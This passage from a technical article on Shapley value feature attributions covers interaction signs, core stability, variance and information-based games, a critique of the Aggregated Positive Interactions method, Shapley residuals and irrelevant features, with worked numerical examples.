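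Most loan applicants have some features that count for them and some that count against them. With three or more such features, at least one pair affects the decision in the same direction and at least one pair in opposite directions. On any stretch where the curve bends strictly one way, some interactions are positive and others negative, so the game is neither supermodular nor submodular.

### Explaining 1 − p instead of p

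The sign flip between approval and rejection scores in log-odds also occurs with the probabilities p and 1 − p. Subtracting each game's value at the empty set leaves v(S) = p(S) − p(∅) for one class and −v(S) for the other, so if one class's game is supermodular, the other's is submodular.

In the logistic example that starts at 1.8%, explaining the probability that the outcome will not occur gives each feature an attribution 14 percentage points below its value alone. The attribution is then in the anticore instead of the core, as Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues note for submodular games in general. Switching between the two probabilities flips the game's sign, and only an additive game, one with no interactions, is supermodular with either sign. So if a two-class model has any interaction for a given input, at most one of its two probabilities gives a supermodular game.

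Explaining the log-odds avoids the problem for logistic regression under baseline or marginal removal, because the game is then additive and each feature's attribution is exactly what it adds. However, log-odds are harder to interpret, and this approach doesn't help when the model's log-odds contain interactions.

### Removing features with data

Marginal removal gives a supermodular game if every single-baseline game that it averages is supermodular. The difficulty is that a typical input lies above some baselines and below others. For the model f = x₁x₂, the interaction under marginal removal works out as

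(x₁ − the mean of x₁)(x₂ − the mean of x₂) + the covariance of x₁ and x₂.

The model in Il Idrissi and colleagues' worked example adds two linear terms to this product, and the interaction is 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the features are uncorrelated, the interaction is positive for someone above average on both or below average on both, and negative for someone above average on one and below on the other.

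Conditional removal can create interactions in a model that has none. Let f = x₂, which ignores x₁. Both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). Given x₁ = 1, the expected value of x₂ is 0.8.

| Removal method | Neither present | Only x₁ present | Only x₂ present | Both present | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.4, 0.6 |

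The marginal game is additive, and x₂ gets all the credit. In the conditional game, x₁ adds 0.8 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives after x₂, so its Shapley value is 0.4. Any division in the core must give x₁ at least 0.8 and x₂ at least 1, but the total is only 1, so the core is empty. The negative interaction comes from the data, in which x₁ carries much of the information in x₂, and not from any substitution in the model.

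Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a feature like x₁ should receive credit. Researchers looking for proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race, want it to receive credit, while others regard such credit as a paradox. Because the core is empty, anyone who chooses conditional removal to find proxies should expect the attribution to be unstable for many inputs, though this does not settle the dispute.

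The same conditional game is supermodular for inputs with x₁ ≤ 0, because its interaction is −0.8x₁. At the input (−1, 1), the interaction is +0.8 and the Shapley values are −0.4 and 1.4. These are in the core because they exceed the features' values alone, which are −0.8 and 1. The interaction averages zero over the whole population.

Under conditional removal, each interaction averages to zero over all inputs, for every model and every distribution. This is because the average conditional value of a coalition S equals the model's mean output, whatever S is, so the average game is constant. If a given pair and coalition have a positive interaction at some inputs, they must have a negative one at others. No model therefore gives a supermodular game for every input unless all its games are additive. The same is true of marginal removal when the features are independent, because the two methods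 then coincide.

The argument concerns averages, not numbers of people, so a model could have slightly positive interactions for most inputs and strongly negative ones for a few. Still, the argument rules out certifying a model once and then trusting all its explanations of single predictions.

### Variance explained

The positive and negative interactions no longer cancel if the value function measures the size of a departure from the mean instead of its direction. Squaring the difference between the conditional value and the mean output, and then averaging over all inputs, gives

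v(S) = Var(E[f | X_S]),

the variance in the model's output that the features in S can explain. The Shapley values of this game are known as Shapley effects. They describe a model's behaviour over a population, not a single prediction.

With independent features this game is always supermodular, whatever the model. The reason is a decomposition that Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, summarise. Start with the mean output. For each feature, take the expected output given that feature and subtract the mean. For each pair, take the expected output given both and subtract the mean and the two single-feature pieces. Continuing in this way splits f into one piece for every set of features. If the features are independent, the pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. The expected output given X_S is the sum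 of the pieces whose features all lie in S. Hence

v(S) = the sum of σ²(T) over all sets T inside S,

where σ²(T) is the variance of the piece for T. Values that add up in this way identify the dividends, so d(T) = σ²(T). A variance cannot be negative, and a game with no negative dividends is supermodular.

Owen proved this in 2014 and showed that the Shapley effect lies between two older measures of a feature's importance, the lower and upper Sobol' indices, which are much easier to compute. The lower index is the variance the feature explains alone, and the upper index is the sum of σ²(T) over all sets T that contain the feature. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, each of the three terms has variance 1. Each feature therefore has a lower index of 1, an upper index of 2 and a Shapley effect of 1.5.

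Supermodularity in this game does not show that features are complements in the everyday sense. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coins, each worth 0 or 1, and let f = max(x₁, x₂). The variance of f is 3/16, and each coin alone explains 1/16. The interaction is therefore +1/16, although the two coins are substitutes in an explanation of the output at (1, 1). The rule min(x₁, x₂) gives the same variance game. Explaining 1 − f instead of f doesn't change the game, because the variance is the same. The guarantee covers every model, but it comes with a value function that does not distinguish "either one is enough" from "both are needed".

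The guarantee also depends on how the analyst sets up the variance game. Owen and Prieur report a proof that the Shapley effects stay the same if the value function is instead E[Var(f | X_rest)], the variance that remains on average when all the features outside S are known. In the coin example, each coin is then worth 2/16 alone and the pair is still worth 3/16, so the interaction becomes −1/16. Each coin receives 1.5/16 in both games, which is more than its value alone in the first game and less than its value alone in the second. In general, measuring what is lost when a group leaves the full set, instead of what the group explains alone, keeps the Shapley values and flips the signs of the interactions.

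### Variance with dependent features

When the features are dependent, the terms of the decomposition are correlated, so their variances no longer sum to the variance of the model's output. Lamboni (2026) notes in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects* that the Shapley effect may then fall outside the bounds that hold under independence.

Owen and Prieur give the example f = x₁, where x₁ and the unused input x₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The Shapley effects are 1 − ρ²/2 for x₁ and ρ²/2 for x₂. Alone, x₁ explains all the variance and x₂ explains ρ² of it, so the interaction is −ρ². Any nonzero correlation therefore gives x₁ less than it explains alone, which puts the attribution outside the core. Owen and Prieur consider the attribution reasonable, and they recommend Shapley effects for dependent inputs because these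 are never negative, unlike the importances from an earlier method. However, non-negativity is a weaker property than core membership.

Dependence can produce positive as well as negative interactions. For f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with jointly normal features of variance 1, the interaction is −2ρβ₁β₂ − ρ²(β₁² + β₂²). With β₁ = β₂ = 1 and ρ = −0.5, it is +0.5. Each feature alone explains little of f because the other tends to offset it, but together they explain f completely.

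The variance game of Delbianco and Tohmé, which holds the features outside S at a baseline, gives different interaction signs for linear models. Its value v(S) is the variance of the sum of β_i x_i over S. Expanding that variance gives each single feature a dividend of β_i²σ_ii and each pair a dividend of 2β_iβ_jσ_ij, where σ_ij is the covariance of x_i and x_j and σ_ii is the variance of x_i. Larger sets have dividends of zero. The game is therefore supermodular if and only if β_iβ_jσ_ij ≥ 0 for every pair, that is, if no two features make negatively correlated contributions to the prediction.

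The two versions of explained variance disagree even for f = x₁ + x₂:

| Correlation | Value function | Each feature alone | Both | Interaction | Shapley value of each | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Others held at baseline | 1 | 3 | +1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Conditional expectation | 2.25 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| −0.5 | Others held at baseline | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | No |
| −0.5 | Conditional expectation | 0.25 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

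If x₁ and x₂ are positively correlated, we can infer a good deal about x₂ from x₁, so the features overlap as sources of information. But varying both at once spreads the output more than varying each separately would suggest, so they are complements as sources of variation. Which description is relevant depends on the analyst's question, and readers can't infer that question from the Shapley values alone.

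In the baseline version, a linear model can have some negative dividends and still have a stable attribution. If the features in a group S contribute a total of A to the prediction and the remaining features contribute B, then the group is worth Var(A) and its Shapley values add up to Var(A) + Cov(A, B). The group therefore receives less than it is worth exactly when A and B are negatively correlated. Checking every pair of features is quick, but if that doesn't settle whether the attribution is stable, checking every group takes exponentially many comparisons.

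### Information about a target

Some importance measures concern the data instead of a fitted model, and ask how much a set of features reveals about a target Y, such as whether a borrower defaults. A natural value function is the mutual information,

v(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S).

Here H(Y) is the entropy of Y, its uncertainty in bits, and H(Y | X_S) is the average uncertainty left in Y once the features in S are known. Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, note that under ideal conditions this equals the improvement in the best possible predictor when it may use S, which is another common measure.

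Two different independence assumptions give this game opposite signs. To see why, rewrite the marginal contribution of feature i, as *Learning and Optimization with Submodular Functions* (2015) does:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = H(X_i | X_S) − H(X_i | X_S, Y).

The two terms on the right measure uncertainty about feature i, first without knowing the target and then knowing it. Neither can rise as S grows, because knowing more features never increases uncertainty on average.

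If the features are independent, the first term of the marginal contribution H(X_i | X_S) − H(X_i | X_S, Y) always equals H(X_i). The second term can only fall or stay the same as S grows, so the marginal contribution never decreases and the game is supermodular.

If instead the features are independent once the target is known, H(X_i | X_S, Y) stays at H(X_i | Y). H(X_i | X_S) cannot rise as S grows, so neither can the marginal contribution, and the game is submodular. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove this result and point out that it covers naive Bayes classifiers, which assume this independence. They wanted submodularity because it guarantees that picking the most informative sensor at each step does nearly as well as the best possible selection, but its diminishing returns also undermine the stability of a Shapley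 attribution.

Krause and Guestrin also give an example with independent features. X₁ and X₂ are fair coin flips, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one flip gives no information about Y, but knowing both gives the full 1 bit. The interaction is therefore +1 bit, and each flip has a Shapley value of half a bit.

For the opposite case, let Y be a fair coin and let two sensors each report it correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. One sensor provides 0.53 bits about Y and both provide 0.74, so the interaction is −0.32. Each sensor's Shapley value is 0.37 bits, about 0.16 less than it provides alone. Features in real datasets are often like these sensors, imperfect signs of the same underlying condition. Few datasets satisfy either assumption exactly, so one game can contain interactions of both signs.

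Janssen and colleagues avoid this by changing the features. To score feature i, they remove the dependence on it from all the other features, for instance by subtracting the part of each that a linear regression on feature i predicts. Feature i is then independent of the rest, so its marginal contribution cannot fall as more of the altered features are included. Its score is its marginal contribution when added to all of them. They prove that linear regression removes the dependence without losing information when the data are jointly normal. For other data, the removal may be imperfect. The scores are also not Shapley values, so they need not add up to the total information.

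## What do negative interactions do to Shapley attributions?

A negative interaction lowers the Shapley values of both features involved, and it can make a feature with a large effect rank below one with a smaller effect. *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) treats this as a flaw and proposes a rule that leaves out negative interactions. The paper's formula for how interactions enter the Shapley value is correct and useful. Its case for the new rule is weaker, partly because its examples also give reasons to prefer the Shapley ranking.

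### A solo effect plus interactions

The solo effect of feature i is v({i}) − v(∅), the change it makes when no other feature is present. If i arrives later, it may add more or less than this, and the difference comes from its interactions with the features already there. If j arrives first, k second and i third, then i adds

v({i}) − v(∅) + I_ij(∅) + I_ik({j}).

The first interaction turns i's solo effect into what i adds to {j}, and the next one turns that into what i adds to {j, k}. Averaging over all orders gives the form that Chang and colleagues prove:

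φ_i = v({i}) − v(∅) + the sum, over every other feature j and every coalition T without i and j, of [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × I_ij(T).

The weight is the probability that the members of T arrive first, j arrives next, and i arrives later. With two features the weight is 1/2, so each feature receives its solo effect plus half the interaction. If two overlapping features are worth 4 each and 5 together, each receives 4 − 3/2 = 2.5.

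Some features get nearly all their attribution from interaction terms. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) gives the example of "not" in a film review that a classifier labels negative. The word should have almost no effect by itself, but the meaning of the sentence depends on it.

### The argument against efficiency

Chang and colleagues blame the efficiency axiom, which fixes the sum of the attributions. They trace the axiom to the assumption that people cooperate because splitting into separate groups would not produce more in total. When interactions are negative, separate groups of features may produce more than all the features together. The total is then too small for every feature to receive as much as it could add alone.

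That assumption holds in every superadditive game, including the glove market, so a negative interaction alone doesn't break it. But it does fail for the two overlapping features, which are worth 8 separately and 5 together.

Chang and colleagues name two causes of negative interactions in models. One is redundancy, where several features do the same job, so those added later contribute little. The other is saturation, where the output is already close to its limit. They expect both in deep networks, where max pooling, a common step in image classifiers, keeps only the largest value in each small region, and the attention mechanism in language models uses the softmax function, which compresses scores into a fixed range.

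### Redundancy in a max function

Their redundancy example has eight features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

With all features present, the output is 4 + 7 = 11. Feature 8 alone adds 7. If feature 5 is already present, the second max is 6 and feature 8 adds only 1, so I₅₈(∅) = 7 − 6 − 7 = −6. Features 6 and 7 have the same effect, but once any one of the three is present, adding the others doesn't lower feature 8's contribution further. At least one of the three comes before feature 8 in three-quarters of all orders, so feature 8's Shapley value is 7 − 6 × 3/4 = 2.5.

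Negative interactions reduce feature 4's attribution much less than feature 8's. Feature 4 adds 4 alone, but 3 if any of features 1, 2 and 3 is already present. At least one of them comes before it in 3/4 of orderings, so its attribution is 4 − 1 × 3/4 = 3.25. This is higher than feature 8's attribution, even though feature 8 adds 7 alone. Chang and colleagues find this counterintuitive.

### Saturation in a sigmoid

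The saturation example uses the sigmoid function σ, the S-shaped curve from logistic regression:

f = 10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄).

With no features present, each term is 5. Feature 1 alone raises the first term to 9.99, feature 2 alone raises it to 9.98, and both together raise it to 10.00. Either feature alone produces nearly the full increase, so their interaction is negative, at −4.97. Feature 1's Shapley value is its solo effect of 4.99 plus half the interaction, which is 2.51.

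The second term is far from its upper bound. Feature 3 alone adds 3.81, its interaction with feature 4 is only −0.15, and its Shapley value is 3.73. Again, the feature with the larger solo effect receives less attribution.

### Aggregated Positive Interactions

The proposed remedy, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), keeps the formula and sets every negative interaction to zero:

API_i = v({i}) − v(∅) + the sum, over the same j and T, of [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × max(I_ij(T), 0).

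API changes nothing in a supermodular game, because there are no negative interactions to remove. In the max example, API gives feature 8 a score of 7 and feature 4 a score of 4. In the sigmoid example, features 1 and 3 get 4.99 and 3.81. These scores are the features' solo effects, because neither example contains a positive interaction. In any game without positive interactions, testing each feature alone gives the API scores.

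Chang and colleagues present API as giving up efficiency, but it also gives up additivity. Suppose two features have an interaction of +1 in one decision tree and −1 in another. API credits each feature with an extra 1/2 in the first tree and nothing in the second. The sum of the two trees has no interaction, so the extra credit for the sum is zero. An analyst therefore can't explain a forest by adding up the API scores for its trees.

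The estimator for API adds the features one at a time in a random order. When a feature j joins the set T of features already added, the estimator computes j's interaction with each feature not yet added, replaces negative values with zero, and credits the rest to those later features. Averaging these credits over many orders and adding each feature's solo effect gives an unbiased estimate. This requires many model evaluations, about 80,000 per order for an image cut into 400 patches.

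For differentiable models Chang and colleagues use a cheaper approximation based on gradients:

I_ij(T) ≈ [∂_i v(T ∪ {j}) − ∂_i v(T)] × (x_i − b_i).

Here ∂_i v(T) is the slope of the output with respect to feature i when the features in T have their input values and the rest have their baseline values b. One backward pass through a network gives the slopes for all features, so an order takes about 400 passes. Ten orders took about 55 seconds on one GPU, and the attributions were stable after about 30.

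This approximation can be very inaccurate near saturation. In the sigmoid example, the slope for feature 1 is 17.5 at the baseline and 0.17 once feature 2 is present. The estimated interaction is therefore −17.3, while the true one is −4.97. The error doesn't affect API because the term becomes zero anyway, but a Shapley value computed from the same estimate would be −3.67 instead of 2.51.

### Tests on image and text classifiers

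Chang and colleagues tried API on VGG19 and ResNet50, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet photos, and on BERT, a language model trained here to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They cut each image into a 20 × 20 grid of patches and sampled 100 orders per image and 300 per review. One baseline, an "approximated Shapley value", also samples orders but keeps every interaction.

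On VGG19, API concentrated credit on a red panda's eyes, nose and front paws, and on the wheels and windows of a sports car. Approximated Shapley values spread credit more widely. API's concentrated maps are easier to read, but that isn't evidence that they describe the classifier more accurately. If the approximated Shapley values also used the gradient shortcut, some of the spread may be estimation error.

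For ResNet50, Chang and colleagues added two established methods. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to sampled coalitions (here 40,000), and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. They recorded the class score after inserting the top 30% of patches and after deleting the bottom 30%. API generally did better, but KernelSHAP sometimes outscored it, which they suggest may be due to API's gradient approximation.

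The headline figure of 30% lower complexity comes from another test. They inserted patches from the highest attribution down until the predicted class probabilities almost matched those for the full image. The average number of patches needed was:

| Method | Patches needed, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| API | 203 |
| KernelSHAP | 272 |
| Approximated Shapley value | 282 |
| Integrated gradients | 343 |

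API beats KernelSHAP by 25% and integrated gradients by 41%, a real gain on this test, but redundancy doesn't explain it. In the max example, inserting features in order of API score adds 8 first, then 5, 6 and 7, which contribute nothing further, and then 4, so it takes five features to reach the full output of 11. The Shapley order starts with 4 and 8 and reaches 11 with those two. In the sigmoid example, the top two features by Shapley value recover 8.80 of the 8.91 points to be divided, while the top two by API recover 5.00.

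So the Shapley value does better than API on this test for the two functions meant to show API's strength. API's better result on photographs must come from something else, perhaps positive interactions between patches of the same object or noise in the competing estimates. The experiments don't show which.

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, provide independent evidence that Shapley rankings can do poorly at recovering a prediction from a few features. They studied linear models with correlated features under conditional removal. With two features, the Shapley value ranked the less informative one first for some inputs, and such inputs became more common as the correlation rose. They too propose dropping efficiency.

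But efficiency can't spoil a ranking, because multiplying every attribution by the same positive constant leaves the order unchanged, as Kwon and Zou themselves note. Scaling the API scores in the max example by 11/32 makes them add up to 11, with feature 8 still ahead of feature 4 by 2.4 to 1.4. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to linearity, the axiom that includes additivity. It constructs two four-player games for which the Shapley order is the best possible insertion order, but for the sum of the two games the Shapley order is the worst possible.

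The BERT results are two film reviews with the top 20% of tokens highlighted. In the negative review, the approximated Shapley value highlights only "hardly be", while API highlights "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". In the positive one, API highlights "i really liked this movie". API's highlights look like better explanations to a human reader, but two reviews are very little evidence, and the words a reader finds important may not be the ones BERT used.

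### Is splitting the credit a mistake?

The API scores in the max example add up to 32, for an output of 11:

| Features | Effect alone | Effect of removal from the full input | Shapley value | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (each) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 5, 6, 7 (each) | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Total | 32 | 4 | 11 | 32 |

The 32 would come from running the model eight times, with a single feature each time, and adding up the results. But the model produces one output for one input, so the other 21 units aren't part of the prediction.

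Whether feature 8 is under-credited depends on the standard of comparison. Removing feature 8 from the full input lowers the prediction by only 1, because the second max is still 6 with features 5, 6 and 7 present. Removing feature 4 lowers it by 3, the largest drop for any feature, and feature 4 also has the largest Shapley value. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction for predictive accuracy, between what a variable contributes alone, what it contributes after all the others, and the Shapley average over every stage in between.

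With two features, the Shapley value lies halfway between the solo effect and the removal effect. A negative interaction therefore puts it below the solo effect and above the removal effect, and a positive one does the reverse. *Shapley Sets* (2023) criticizes the positive case. In f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, explained at (1, 1, 1) with independent features that average zero, every feature gets 1, although changing x₂ or x₃ would have twice the impact of changing x₁. If falling short of some benchmark counts as undervaluation, positive interactions also cause it, and API leaves the attributions in those cases unchanged.

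*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers two indicators that record the same missed payment. Removing either one loses no information, so a measure based on removal gives both zero, even though the missed payment matters. The Shapley value gives each half the evidence. API would give each the full amount if the evidence counts towards the score being explained. Splitting the evidence seems sensible if a lender wants attributions that add up, but it is a poor answer for someone who wants to know whether one indicator would have been enough.

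Work on causal responsibility supports reducing a player's share of the credit when there is redundancy. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a voter's degree of responsibility for a result as 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest other votes that would have to change to make that voter's vote decisive. Each of the winner's voters has responsibility 1 in a 6–5 win, but only 1/6 in an 11–0 win. If the winner's voters are the players and six votes are needed to win, each voter's Shapley value also falls, from 1/6 in the 6–5 win to 1/11 in the 11–0 win.

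Each voter's API rises from 1/6 in a win that depended on every vote to 6/11 in a landslide. In any order of arrival, the fifth voter makes the next one decisive, which is a positive interaction with everyone still to come. The sixth voter settles the result and cancels that gain for the rest, but API leaves out the cancellation, so everyone who arrives sixth or later keeps a full point. Giving each voter over three times as much credit in the landslide is hard to defend as a measure of contribution to the result.

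API's generous scoring makes more sense when the aim is to learn about the world from data. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) describe a scientist ranking genes by their relevance to a disease. If several measurements track the same mechanism, splitting the credit makes the mechanism look less important the more often the scientist measures it. In their example, duplicating a feature lowers its Shapley value from 0.65 to 0.15, below two features it had easily outranked. Their alternative scores each feature by its largest marginal contribution to any coalition, so duplicates don't affect the scores. When no interaction is positive, the largest contribution is the feature's solo effect, so the score is the same as API's. Catav and colleagues distinguish learning about the world from explaining a given model, where an engineer wants to know which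 of the correlated features the model uses.

The opposite extreme, the minimum, suits someone who wants to drop features. A feature can have a positive Shapley value and still be redundant, so *MinShap* (2026) replaces the Shapley average with a minimum over marginal contributions.

### When a negative interaction carries meaning

Negative interactions can arise when one feature cancels the effect of others, as well as from redundancy and saturation. Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant who has enough income (x₁) and a deposit (x₂), unless there is a default on record (x₃): f = x₁x₂(1 − x₃). Income and deposit together give a score of 1, but adding the default reduces it to 0, and the lender refuses the loan.

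| Feature | Shapley value | API |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Deposit | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Default on record | −1/3 | 0 |

API gives the default a score of zero, although the default alone caused the refusal. Chang and colleagues consider this an advantage because, when solo effects are zero, a zero API score means a feature can't raise the output in any context. That is true of the default here. But a rejected applicant needs to know what lowered the output, and API doesn't show that. API doesn't make the attribution stable either, since income and deposit are worth 1 together but receive 2/3.

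The sign of an interaction also can't distinguish redundancy from a real reversal of meaning. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) appended phrases to openings such as "this movie is" and measured how a sentiment model's positivity score changed. In "horribly bad", the two words are mostly redundant. In "not bad", each word lowers the score alone, but the model detects the negation when they appear together. An interaction is the synergistic part of the effect minus the redundant part, and by Jansma's results it is positive for both phrases. Both interactions become negative if the model scores negativity instead, because every sign reverses. API would then delete both, and "not" and "bad" would each keep full credit for making the review sound negative.

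This dependence on the chosen class affects ordinary features too. If the score is the log-odds of approval, API gives 4 to each of the two overlapping features that are worth 4 alone and 5 together. If the score is instead the log-odds of rejection, their interaction becomes +3 and API gives each −2.5, whereas the Shapley values only change sign.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that in regression, where a fall in the output has its own meaning, removing every negative interaction could misrepresent some variables. If the overlap example were a predicted energy saving of 5 units from two home improvements, their API scores would total 8, and a homeowner who added them up would expect to save 3 units more than the model predicts. Chang and colleagues suggest replacing max(I, 0) with a function suited to the task. They tried one that shrinks negative interactions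 instead of removing them, and on an ImageNet classifier it produced maps much like API's.

Shrinking still mixes the interactions into a single number per feature. Reporting them separately would keep the information, but *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) notes that a negative value can indicate either suppression or redundancy. It adds a separate redundancy score that checks whether either feature alone would nearly suffice. Reporting interactions separately is already practical for short texts. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) found that interaction scores could detect redundant words even in a commercial model that returns its probabilities rounded to two decimals.

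## What does a Shapley value leave out about interactions?

Most explanations report Shapley values without interaction scores. The earlier max and min models had opposite interactions but the same Shapley values, so Shapley values alone are not enough to determine whether an attribution is stable.

### Four games with the same attribution

Suppose four models each use the same three yes-or-no features, which are all 1 in the input and all 0 in the baseline. An AND model outputs 1 only if all three features are 1, an OR model if at least one is, and a majority model if at least two are. The fourth model outputs the average of the three features.

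| Model | One feature present | Two present | All three present | Shapley value of each | Largest excess of a smaller group | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | Every division without negative shares |
| Average | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | Only 1/3 each |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Empty |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Empty |

Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 in all four models. Under AND, the last feature to arrive raises the output from 0 to 1. Under OR the first feature does this, and under majority the second does. Each feature is equally likely to arrive in any position, so its average contribution is 1/3. In the average model, every feature adds 1/3 whenever it arrives.

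Under AND, every group smaller than the full set is worth 0, so the core contains every division of the total without negative shares. In the average model, each feature must get at least 1/3, which uses up the total, so the core contains only the equal split. Under OR, each feature must get at least 1, but the total is only 1, so the core is empty. The core is also empty under majority, where each pair must get at least 1. Adding up the three pairs' shares counts each feature twice, so the sum is 2, less than the required 3.

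Pairwise interactions are never negative under AND and never positive under OR. Under majority, each pair of features has an interaction of +1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present. A chart of the Shapley values doesn't show these differences, because it has three equal bars in all three cases.

### How much disappears

With v(∅) set to 0, a game on n features has 2ⁿ − 1 values that can vary freely, while its Shapley attribution has only n. The Shapley value is a linear function of the game and can produce any list of n numbers, so the games whose Shapley values are all zero form a space of dimension 2ⁿ − 1 − n, called the null space. This dimension is 4 for three features, 1,013 for ten, and over a million for twenty. Adding a nonzero null-space game to another game changes the values of some coalitions but not the attribution.

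Dividends give a basis for this space. For each set T of two or more features, one basis game has d(T) = 1, a dividend of −1/|T| for each member of T on its own, and zero for all other dividends. Each member's share of d(T) is 1/|T|, which cancels its own dividend, so every Shapley value is zero. There are 2ⁿ − 1 − n such sets, which equals the dimension of the space.

For a pair, the building block assigns −1/2 to each feature alone and 0 to both together. Subtracting ten copies of it from any game raises the value of each of the two features alone by 5 without changing any Shapley value, and subtracting more copies makes the excess as large as we like. An additive game can also produce any list of Shapley values, and the list is in that game's core. Every attribution is therefore compatible with perfect stability and with any amount of instability.

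Li and colleagues use the null space to show that Shapley rankings can be unreliable. They score a ranking by adding features from the top down and summing the model's outputs along the way. They prove that, with three or more players, the possible orders can be divided into at least two groups such that, for any game and any chosen group, adding a suitable null-space game puts all the best-scoring orders in that group.

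An example with three features shows this. Start with an additive game in which features 1, 2 and 3 are worth 3, 2 and 1. Adding them in the order 1, 2, 3 gives outputs of 3, 5 and 6, which sum to 14, the highest total of any order. Now lower the values of {1} and {2, 3} from 3 to 0. The Shapley values are still 3, 2 and 1, because feature 1 contributes 3 less when it is added first and 3 more when it is added last, and the changes for the other two features also cancel. But the order 1, 2, 3 now scores 0 + 5 + 6 = 11, which is less than the 2 + 5 + 6 = 13 for the order 2, 1, 3.

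Linearity, which Li and colleagues drop in their own rules, only partly explains why Shapley values lose information about interactions. Any continuous rule that turns 2ⁿ − 1 numbers into n must give some different games the same attribution, whether or not it is linear. With a linear rule, if adding a change to one game leaves its attribution the same, adding any multiple of that change to any other game does too.

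### Shapley residuals

In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) measure what each feature's Shapley value leaves out. They treat coalitions as the corners of a cube, with an edge wherever one feature joins a coalition. For feature i, they assign i's marginal contribution to each edge where i joins and 0 to every other edge. If i adds the same amount to every coalition, these numbers exactly match the differences between corner values in some game. Otherwise, they use the game whose differences come closest in squared error. That game's value for the full set, minus its value for the empty set, is i's Shapley value. The residual consists of the errors left on the edges.

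Here is the calculation for feature 1 in the earlier overlap example, where each feature is worth 4 alone and the pair is worth 5:

| Edge | Feature 1's marginal contribution | Closest game | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 joins the empty set | 4 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 joins {2} | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 joins the empty set | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 joins {1} | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

The closest game assigns the full set a value of 3.25 − 0.75 = 2.5, which is the Shapley value. The length of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 1.5. With two features, this length is always half the size of the interaction.

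That length does not show the sign of the interaction. If the pair were worth 11 instead of 5, the interaction would be +3 and the length would still be 1.5, but the attribution would be in the core. Likewise, with three features, the squared length for each feature is 5/12 under both AND and OR, compared with 2/3 under majority and 0 for the average. If all the residuals are zero, the game is additive and the attribution is stable. A large residual indicates interactions but does not show whether they help or hurt stability.

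It is still a useful warning. For example, Kumar and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one input, the average prediction is 0.24. Knowing only the light raises it to 0.40, knowing only the hour gives 0.25, and knowing both gives 0.01. Light therefore adds 0.16 if it comes first and subtracts 0.24 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.04. A reader would probably conclude that light hardly matters here, but the residual has a length of 0.20, five times the size of the attribution.

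The exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, which limits it to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues also leave open whether people would make better decisions if they saw the residuals.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Averaging over contexts can also hide which features determine a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define relevance logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their input values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is a set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.

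One of Huang and Marques-Silva's classifiers outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1, and x₃ if x₁ = 0. At the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. The only minimal set of features that guarantees this output when fixed is {x₁, x₂}, so x₃ is irrelevant. But the Shapley value of x₃ is 1/8, compared with −1/4 for x₁ and −3/8 for x₂. These values are exact, so estimation error doesn't explain why x₃ has a nonzero value. Huang and Marques-Silva assume that all combinations of feature values are equally likely, which makes marginal and conditional removal agree.

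An irrelevant feature can even get the largest Shapley value. One function in Huang and Marques-Silva's *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) works like an alarm with a master switch and three sensors that sounds only if the switch and exactly two sensors are on. When everything is on, the alarm is silent. With all three sensors on, it would be silent whether the switch was on or off, so the switch is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 0.172 and each sensor's is −0.120.

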